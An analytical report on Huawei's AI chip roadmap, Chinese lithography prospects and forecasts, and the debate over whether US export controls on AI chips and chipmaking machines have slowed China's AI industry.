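In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of its next AI chips. It now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than previously planned.

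Before this change, Epoch AI projected that Nvidia's best chip in 2027, Rubin, would do arithmetic 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best, the Ascend 950. The Ascend 960 should be twice as fast as the 950, so Rubin would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip once the 960DT is on sale.

Total computing power will grow less than the speed of each chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the extra speed has to come from larger dies or more of them, which means each chip uses more of SMIC's wafers. We also can't tell much from a launch date about how many chips will be available. If it takes eight months to turn a wafer into finished packages, chips that are ready by the end of March 2027 come from wafers that SMIC started by about July 2026.

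### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term plan for better chips without EUV is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two stacked dies. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on the facing surfaces directly, allowing far more connections than the solder bumps inside a stack of HBM. Some signals can then travel a short distance between the dies instead of crossing one die on a long wire, which saves time and power. The transistors are still the ones SMIC can print with DUV, but up to twice as many fit in the same footprint.

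Huawei has started by folding its phone chips. Its folded 2026 Kirin has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 54% more than its predecessor. Huawei also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured these at different settings, so the chip can't deliver both at once. Huawei plans to release its first folded Ascend AI chip, the 990, in 2030.

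AI chips are harder to fold because they are larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's phone-chip example, the yield is 70% for phone dies and 12% for 800-square-millimetre dies. At those yields, about half of two-die phone stacks would have two good dies, compared with about 1% of stacks made from the larger dies. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid most of that loss, but not the failures in bonding itself. AI chips would also be harder to cool, since an Ascend draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip draws perhaps 10.

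China is fairly well placed to solve these problems. It has large packaging companies, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. US controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year.

But Nvidia also plans to stack logic, in its Feynman chip in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that two layers on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process would give Feynman over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for that year's Ascend. Folding also doesn't reduce the silicon needed for each transistor, because a chip with two layers of logic takes about twice the wafer area of a chip with one. LogicFolding can therefore make each Ascend better, but it doesn't let SMIC produce more transistors. It doesn't supply any HBM either,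 although Huawei hopes eventually to bond memory directly onto logic, which would increase bandwidth.

### Chinese-made DUV scanners

China will need more scanners to make more transistors, and it has begun to build its own. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a July Reuters story in The Straits Times, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the first machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on production lines.

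*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. But China doesn't need that many to expand its AI chip production. If one good scanner supports 2,400 N+3 wafers a month, as assumed earlier, 20 scanners half as productive would support 24,000, about five times what Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend 950s requires.

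Quality is therefore a bigger obstacle than quantity. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nm through multipatterning, which requires precise alignment. Aishengna has published no figures for the machine's speed or alignment. The *Financial Times* judged the prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025 to be on par with an ASML model from 2008. Less accurate machines could still help by printing the coarser layers, which would free SMIC's ASML scanners for the finest layers.

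The new machines also depend on foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that supplier delays limited production in 2026. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the projection lenses come from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If so, China isn't yet making these machines in large numbers entirely with its own parts, and new export controls could interrupt production.

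The July news is compatible with the AI Futures Project's June forecast that Chinese immersion DUV would not be commercially important until the mid-2030s, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* presents the news as an embarrassment for the project. The forecast concerns large-scale production of 7 nm chips, not the first deliveries, and it already took into account a Chinese plan to mass-produce scanners in 2027. ASML needed eight to 11 years to get from a comparable machine to 7 nm production. At that pace, China would get from its 2025 prototype to 7 nm production between 2033 and 2036.

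SMIC may need less time, because it already has a working 7 nm-class process and can compare each new machine with an ASML scanner on the same line. If testing goes well in 2027, Chinese scanners could plausibly start adding to the supply of AI chips in 2028.

### A Chinese EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with extremely precise mirrors. According to Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, built partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor. At the time of the report, it generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and its main weakness was the optics.

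There is no public sign that this has changed. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged that China still relies on DUV while its researchers develop EUV equipment, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026).

That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source is three to five years from mass production. It delivers 15 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's sources, so a scanner using it would need 40 times as long to give a wafer the same dose of light. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts with a different method. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes South Korean professors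 who see such announcements partly as a way to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

Forecasts for Chinese lithography seem to conflict mostly because they concern different milestones. The bank UBS's estimates come from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | High-volume production of machines, 2028–2031 | No machine before about 2036 |
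| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7 nm chip production, 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production, 2037–2044 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Chinese government target | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |

Even if a prototype made working chips, it would be far from producing them in the volumes that AI needs. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with EUV in 2019. China should be faster, because it can recruit people who have done it before and already knows which approach works, whereas ASML tried generating the light with xenon before it settled on tin. But even if China needed only half of ASML's 18 years, counting from 2025, commercial production would start in about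 2034.

### Why the date matters

If China's shortage eases in the early 2030s, how much it matters will depend on when AI can do most scientific research or give an army a large advantage. If such AI arrives in 2028, China's chip output will be only a few percent of Nvidia's, and a delay of several years would matter a great deal. If it arrives in the late 2030s, Chinese developers may have plenty of chips by then, and the shortage will have cost them money and some sales, but perhaps nothing they can't recover.

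A tenfold disadvantage in computing power puts Chinese models roughly ten months behind when methods spread quickly, even if the shortage lasts several years. So if the most important advances come before 2030, the shortage is still decisive only if a lead of some months is enough to matter, or if the lead grows.

The lead could grow if AI takes over much of the work of AI research. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI researcher and give them ten times as much computing power for experiments. The copies would find better methods and use them to build a better model, which would then do better research. Each round would widen the gap with a developer who started with fewer chips.

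Imagine a leader with ten times a follower's computing power, with both growing fivefold a year. Until now, better methods have tripled what each developer can do with the same chips every year, and the follower has picked up new methods at once. AI researchers then raise the leader's yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, an arbitrary figure. The table shows the position after two years:

| When the follower gets the new methods | Leader's advantage, chips and methods combined | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
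|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 times | 7 months |
| Six months late | 30 times | 11 months |
| Never, and its own methods still improve threefold a year | 90 times | 20 months |

If methods take six months to spread, the leader's combined advantage triples, but the lag grows by only one month, from ten months before the speed-up to eleven. When progress is faster, each month of lag represents a larger difference in ability, so the gap could be widening even if the lag looks stable on today's measures.

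How far the lead grows depends largely on how fast methods spread. So far they have spread within months, as reasoning models did. A better method can be a short piece of code or a single idea, which an employee can take to a new job or a spy can steal. Followers would also have their own AI researchers, only somewhat weaker than the leader's, to help work out what the leader had done. If good ideas become harder to find, the leader's gains will slow while followers catch up on the easier ones.

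But a company whose AI does the research has less reason to publish the results or to sell access to its best model, and fewer employees would need to know the details. American developers are already making their models harder to distil. Even if a developer obtained the leader's weights, with a tenth of the leader's computing power it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers.

AI could also help end the shortage sooner. The AI Futures Project expects coding agents to help write the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and thinks better simulations and automated laboratories could reduce time spent on experiments. Chinese engineers could use Chinese models for this even if those models are several months behind the frontier. They would still have to make the mirrors, test the light sources and process real wafers. How much time AI would save them is one of the largest uncertainties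 in the project's forecast.

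## Have the export controls worked?

The export controls have slowed China's production of AI chips, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who used to buy from Nvidia. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what Chinese factories can make, while controls on finished chips raise demand for what those factories do make. Much of the dispute about whether the controls work comes from treating these rules as one policy.

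### What counts as success

American governments have used the controls for different purposes. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that officials traditionally treated export controls as a security measure, not as leverage in negotiations. The Biden administration used them to slow China's development of advanced AI. The Trump administration has been readier to bargain. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, it shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) by David Feith, a former Trump official who favours strict controls. If the aim is to bargain, a control can succeed by winning a concession, even if Washington then lifts it.

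People who mainly want to slow China apply much the same test but disagree about the result. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls work only if they slow China significantly and give the United States time to strengthen its own lead, and that they do neither well enough. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, concludes that well-targeted controls both delay China and gain the United States time.

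Confident early judgments that the controls had succeeded or failed have held up poorly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War export controls, quotes descriptions of Huawei as "crippled," "kneecapped" and "decimated" after the first Trump administration's sanctions. But Huawei now provides most of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips. Blablová and Rahman report that in 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "right behind us." A year later, Huawei's expected output was still less than 4% of Nvidia's.

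### Did the controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency?

Huang made this argument most forcefully. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also blamed overly strict rules for Huawei's progress. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reports his view that Huawei was at most two years behind American chip design.

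Feith replies that Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones, none of which the United States had controlled in a comparable way. Beijing's chip efforts also predate the 2022 rules. FDD dates China's big funding drive to 2014, and Blablová and Rahman note that the country's 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, American officials were already talking in the early 2000s about keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors. CSIS thinks those limits encouraged China to try harder, but they also show that its ambition long predates the 2022 rules.

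However, a government plan does not make companies buy Chinese chips. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market. Of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, and the first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out only in January 2024. Developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software until the controls limited their access to Nvidia's chips.

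The export controls also changed what the Chinese government paid for. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that Beijing had concentrated on manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and that it now spends heavily on chip research too. Huawei similarly turned to Chinese suppliers after Washington cut it off in 2019. Its Pura 70 phone has 33 components from China and five from elsewhere.

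SMIC's record third quarter of 2026 adds only limited support to this case. According to Ma, Chinese customers provided 90.8% of the company's revenue, and sales to them grew 7% in three months, slightly faster than its total sales. This fits a shift towards domestic suppliers. But SMIC attributed its better-than-expected sales to chips that don't need its advanced processes, and a worldwide boom would have helped fill its factories anyway. Ma also reports that China's chip exports more than doubled, to $341 billion in the first ten months of the year. American controls can't easily explain why foreigners bought more Chinese chips, and the global memory shortage probably raised the value of those exports.

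Chinese commentators, even in the same newspaper, disagree about how much the export controls drive China's push for self-reliance. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing technology institute, told Ma that self-reliance was "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightened or eased its rules. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, cites experts who thought tighter curbs could prompt more Chinese innovation. If Xiang is right, the controls did not cause the push for self-reliance, and selling China more chips would not end it.

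Chinese officials and industry figures also have reason to tell Washington that its controls are pointless, but their government's behaviour suggests that the controls matter. China's commerce ministry called American chip policy "overreaching" in May 2025, according to Newsio's *Jensen Huang says U.S. chip restrictions have cut Nvidia's China market share* (2025). Beijing also asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected to gain from the controls.

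The chip controls increased demand for Chinese chips, but the controls on chipmaking machines made those chips harder to produce. Feith considers the restriction on EUV machines the clearest success of the machine controls. Without it, SMIC could have spent years learning to use EUV machines, and would probably make better chips today. Epoch AI concludes that the controls overall have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. The controls may well have made China try harder to build its own supply chain while making that supply chain less capable.

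The export controls have a similar effect on Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, because factories that can't buy the best foreign machines become more willing to try local ones. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* puts China's self-sufficiency in such equipment at 13.6% in 2024, compared with a target of about 50% for 2025. Only the share of equipment that Chinese factories actually buy at home, not the target, can show whether the controls have sped up this change.

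### Why has Beijing limited H200 imports?

China's government has kept out some of the chips Washington allows Chinese companies to buy, which is odd if those companies are so short of computing power. McGuire thought the earlier refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The only other explanation he gave, which he thought much less likely, was that Beijing didn't understand how severe its shortage was.

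Feith also suggests that some officials may want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips instead of the H200, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Feith adds that Chinese companies may have been getting better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, which would make H200s less urgent.

Beijing's guidance to use H200s for training and, where possible, Chinese chips for inference fits rather well with a wish to protect Huawei. It reserves inference for Huawei, whose chips do that best, and allows Nvidia's chips for training, where Huawei's are weakest. A government that only wanted better terms from Washington would not need to distinguish between training and inference.

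Bargaining may still have played a part. Washington has not offered Blackwells, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept them in large numbers. If Beijing did, McGuire's explanation would look stronger. The companies themselves evidently want Nvidia's chips, since they ordered millions of a much weaker card.

The controls may have caused Beijing's caution. The United States restricted successive Nvidia chips in 2022, 2023 and April 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason to expect another interruption. This supports Huang's claim that the controls strengthened China's determination, and it suggests that selling chips again may not undo the effect.

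### Would selling weaker chips keep China dependent?

In July 2025, Sacks proposed a compromise in which the United States would withhold its best chips from China but sell it the "deprecated" H20 to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Two months later, he argued more broadly that American companies must be allowed to sell their technology abroad, with security requirements (Inside Trade, 2025, *White House adviser*).

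Huang's version is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips produce models that run best on them, and those models then spread American technology to other countries. According to *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), a summary of part of an interview, he said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's next model ran best on Huawei's chips. He also pointed to the collapse of American telecoms exports after Huawei's rise.

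This argument has some merit. Switching away from Nvidia's software is hard, as DeepSeek found when it failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The controls also push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks these developers may share more details of their models with Huawei than secretive American developers would share with a chip company. DeepSeek's next model, V4, came out the same month as Huang's interview and ran properly from the first day on Huawei's chips, though also on Nvidia's.

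The strategy of selling to China can work only if China lets itself become dependent on American technology. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to get China "addicted" to American AI technology, and ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asks how addicted China is willing to become and whether Washington could later use that dependence as leverage. The same discussion raises another argument for selling, that China might be less likely to start a conflict over Taiwan if it relied on chips made there.

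Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from nearly 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 50% by May 2025. For all but the last few weeks of that period, Nvidia could sell China either its normal chips or weakened versions such as the H20, so selling weaker chips did not stop the decline. Huang could reply that better chips would have preserved Nvidia's share, but that is an argument for selling stronger chips than Sacks proposed.

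Some "weaker" chips are much weaker than others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best American chip with the best one that Nvidia could export to China, using TPP, the performance measure in the US rules. When the H20 was the best exportable chip, the gap was 23.6-fold. Approval of the H200 cut it to 3.54-fold, so an argument for selling H20s doesn't automatically justify selling H200s.

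China's dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if it can threaten to cut off the supply, and each threat gives Chinese buyers more reason to find other suppliers. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Huang, objected that American companies had sold electric cars and iPhones in China without locking in their customers, according to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026).

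Huawei can't meet demand, so for now extra Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's computing power, with little effect on Ascend sales. Nvidia could take more business from Huawei once Chinese factories make enough chips for buyers to have a choice, but Huawei's software may have matured by then.

In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company both owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China. He argues that exporting H200s would let Chinese cloud companies build such data centres for the first time. Feith objects to measuring success by chip sales in China, because those chips could help Chinese cloud companies and AI developers take business from American ones in other countries.

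### Would enough good-enough chips do?

Huang makes this argument most fully in the April 2026 interview, Patel's *Jensen Huang*, which spends more than half an hour on selling AI chips to China. *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic trained its Mythos model on "a fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane capacity" that China has in abundance. He suggested that because China also has plenty of electricity, it could "gang up" more 7 nm chips to make up for their weakness.

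In response, McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Under his most generous assumptions, Huawei could build about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by then, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its own, much smaller systems. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. That is lower than Epoch AI's figure, but the conclusion is the same.

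Cheap electricity doesn't help Huawei finish chips if it has no HBM for them. Huang's argument is stronger for a single model. Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power Mythos took. But one developer with most of Huawei's yearly output could in principle do a very large training run, although sustaining a frontier research effort takes far more computing power.

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, which is that Chinese companies can do without the most advanced Western technology if their "nearly as good" products meet Chinese needs and earn money for further investment. This seems plausible for ordinary chat, but much less so for AI agents on a national scale. CSIS also had hopes for laboratory breakthroughs, such as transistors made from new materials and a carbon-nanotube chip, but the Ascend chips that Huawei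 makes in 2026 use neither.

### Do leaks empty the controls of effect?

Sceptics and supporters largely agree that the controls leak. CSIS points out that companies make chips by the millions and smugglers can easily hide them. In one case it describes, three men allegedly set up a company called "Luxuriate Your Life," bought $390 million of servers with banned Nvidia chips, and sent them to Malaysia.

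Feith, who wants stricter rules, lists even more gaps. The US government created one of them itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved its limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad into a broader rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing that May without formally replacing it. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, until the Commerce Department issued a clarification on 31 May 2026. Feith also warned that Chinese companies might still be able to order advanced chips from foreign foundries such as TSMC.

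The November 2026 rule addresses some of these gaps. It restricts rentals and, as Morrison Foerster explains, makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to treat chips from unapproved designers as exempt from the controls. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that China had exploited such loopholes "for years." Supporters can argue from this that nobody has yet tried the full policy. Sceptics can fairly reply that we should judge a policy by how governments actually enforce it.

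Feith takes China's complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls hurt. But if a lack of smuggling would also be taken as a sign that the controls are watertight, no amount of smuggling can count against them. Prices are a better test, because a smuggled chip would cost only a little more in China than elsewhere if leaks had made the controls ineffective.

AsiaOne's source put the price of a server with Blackwell chips in China at over 20 million yuan in October, or nearly $3 million. If the server holds eight B300s, the chips would cost $320,000 at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. Even if the rest of the server cost another $320,000, the Chinese buyer would be paying more than four times the price abroad. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and sudden demand can also raise prices. Still, such a large markup would be unlikely if the controls had no effect.

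Leaks make it harder to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models, since developers trained many of those models on foreign chips. FDD argues that controls "need not be perfect to be powerful." That is true if the aim is to raise China's costs, but less so if it is to deny China a particular military capability, for which a few thousand smuggled chips may be enough.

### Do lost sales weaken American research?

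The controls have cost American companies billions of dollars. After Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and put its lost revenue at $10.5 billion (Sternlicht 2025, *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, estimates that China makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing this market could in time undermine American companies, because sales pay for research on the next generation of chips.

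If Nvidia spent a tenth of its revenue on research, $10.5 billion in lost sales would mean about $1 billion less for research. Some of that money also goes to its competitor Huawei, which expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and can spend part of it on improving its products.

For now, though, chips are scarce and Nvidia has other customers for almost everything it can make, so when it can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it usually loses only the difference in price. This did not apply to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, and may not apply to the H200s reportedly piled up in Hong Kong. But Ma reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 and thinks computing chips could remain scarce even after mid-2028. If he is right, losing sales in China should do little harm to Nvidia's research before then.

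The long-term loss could be larger than today's sales suggest. McGuire says American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones do, and attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to the lack of chips. China would therefore be a much bigger market without the controls.

Makers of chipmaking equipment are more exposed than Nvidia. Feith says that Dutch and Japanese suppliers sell China tools that American companies can't, so the United States loses the business and China gets the equipment anyway. He uses this to argue that allies should adopt the same rules, though it is also a good argument against acting alone. CSIS mentions the less obvious drawback that foreign companies with a smaller presence in China reportedly find it harder to follow what its chip industry is doing.

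### Controls on machines or on chips?

Sceptics of export controls often accept those on chipmaking machines. CSIS thinks these controls can work even though restricted chips still reach China, because the machines are heavy, sold in small numbers, and need experts to install and maintain them. Feith calls the machines perhaps the most important export-control issue, because a chip gives China computing power today, while a machine lets it make more chips in future.

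The controls on machines and chips affect each other:

| | China can't get the best machines | China can get the best machines |
|---|---|---|
| **China can't buy Nvidia chips** | Chinese factories have eager customers but limited output | Chinese factories have eager customers and the means to supply them |
| **China can buy Nvidia chips** | China has more computing power now, but its factories have fewer customers and limited output | China has more computing power now, and its factories can improve but must compete with Nvidia |

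Strict rules on chips and loose rules on machines are the worst combination for anyone who wants to hold back China's chip industry. Feith complains that American policy has moved partly in that direction, since China still buys enormous volumes of equipment. Strict rules on machines and looser ones on older chips would be consistent with Sacks's plan for the H20. This second approach gives Chinese developers more computing power immediately, a serious drawback for people who expect decisive advances in AI before 2030.

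These positions match the business interests of those who hold them. Nvidia opposed the controls on chips, while ASML opposes a wider ban on DUV machines. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a critical commentary, treats Huang as a chief executive promoting his own company's interests. There is similar reason to be cautious about the views of Dario Amodei, a prominent supporter of controls, because his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers.

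### Facts, timing and aims

Del Sozzo and colleagues use history to argue against the controls. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery and know-how at home during the first industrial revolution, but both spread to the United States and continental Europe. The paper finds little evidence, past or present, that a performance gap created by export controls will last long, and recommends investing in innovation instead.

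An EUV machine may be much harder to copy than a spinning frame. Seven years after the Dutch licence expired, China still doesn't make chips with EUV. Del Sozzo and colleagues also accept that Huawei produces very little compared with Nvidia, and that access to H200s could help China build large, advanced models. They and McGuire therefore agree on much of the present situation and differ mainly about how long it will last. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) takes a position between them, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

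Whether a delay is worth its cost depends partly on how one sees AI. Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with helping to arm North Korea with nuclear weapons. According to *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban*, Huang called the comparison between AI and enriched uranium "lunacy" in an interview and argued that treating China as an enemy would not make the world safer. People who share Amodei's view may accept large commercial losses for a one-year lead, while those who see AI mainly as a market will give more weight to Nvidia's share of it.

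New evidence could settle some of these disputes but not others:

| Claim | What would count against it | Mainly a dispute about |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips hastened Chinese self-sufficiency | Beijing keeps favouring Huawei even when Washington reliably offers better chips | Facts |
| Selling weaker chips keeps China dependent | Chinese developers keep moving their software to Ascends while Nvidia chips are freely on sale | Facts |
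| Good-enough chips in quantity will do | Chinese companies still turn users away after Ascend 950DTs arrive in large numbers | Aims |
| Leaks empty the controls of effect | Smuggled chips keep selling for several times the price abroad | Facts |
| Lost sales weaken American research | Nvidia's research spending and technical lead keep growing after chips stop being scarce | Timing |
| The controls protect an important American lead | Chinese models stay just as close after their developers lose foreign chips | Timing and aims |

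Evidence on the last claim could start to arrive after the February 2027 licence deadline for data centres abroad. If most of those centres stop serving Chinese developers and Chinese models don't fall further behind American ones over the following year or so, supporters will find it harder to argue that a lack of computing power is holding China back. If Chinese models do fall further behind, sceptics will have to explain why, though tighter safeguards against distillation could also be the cause.
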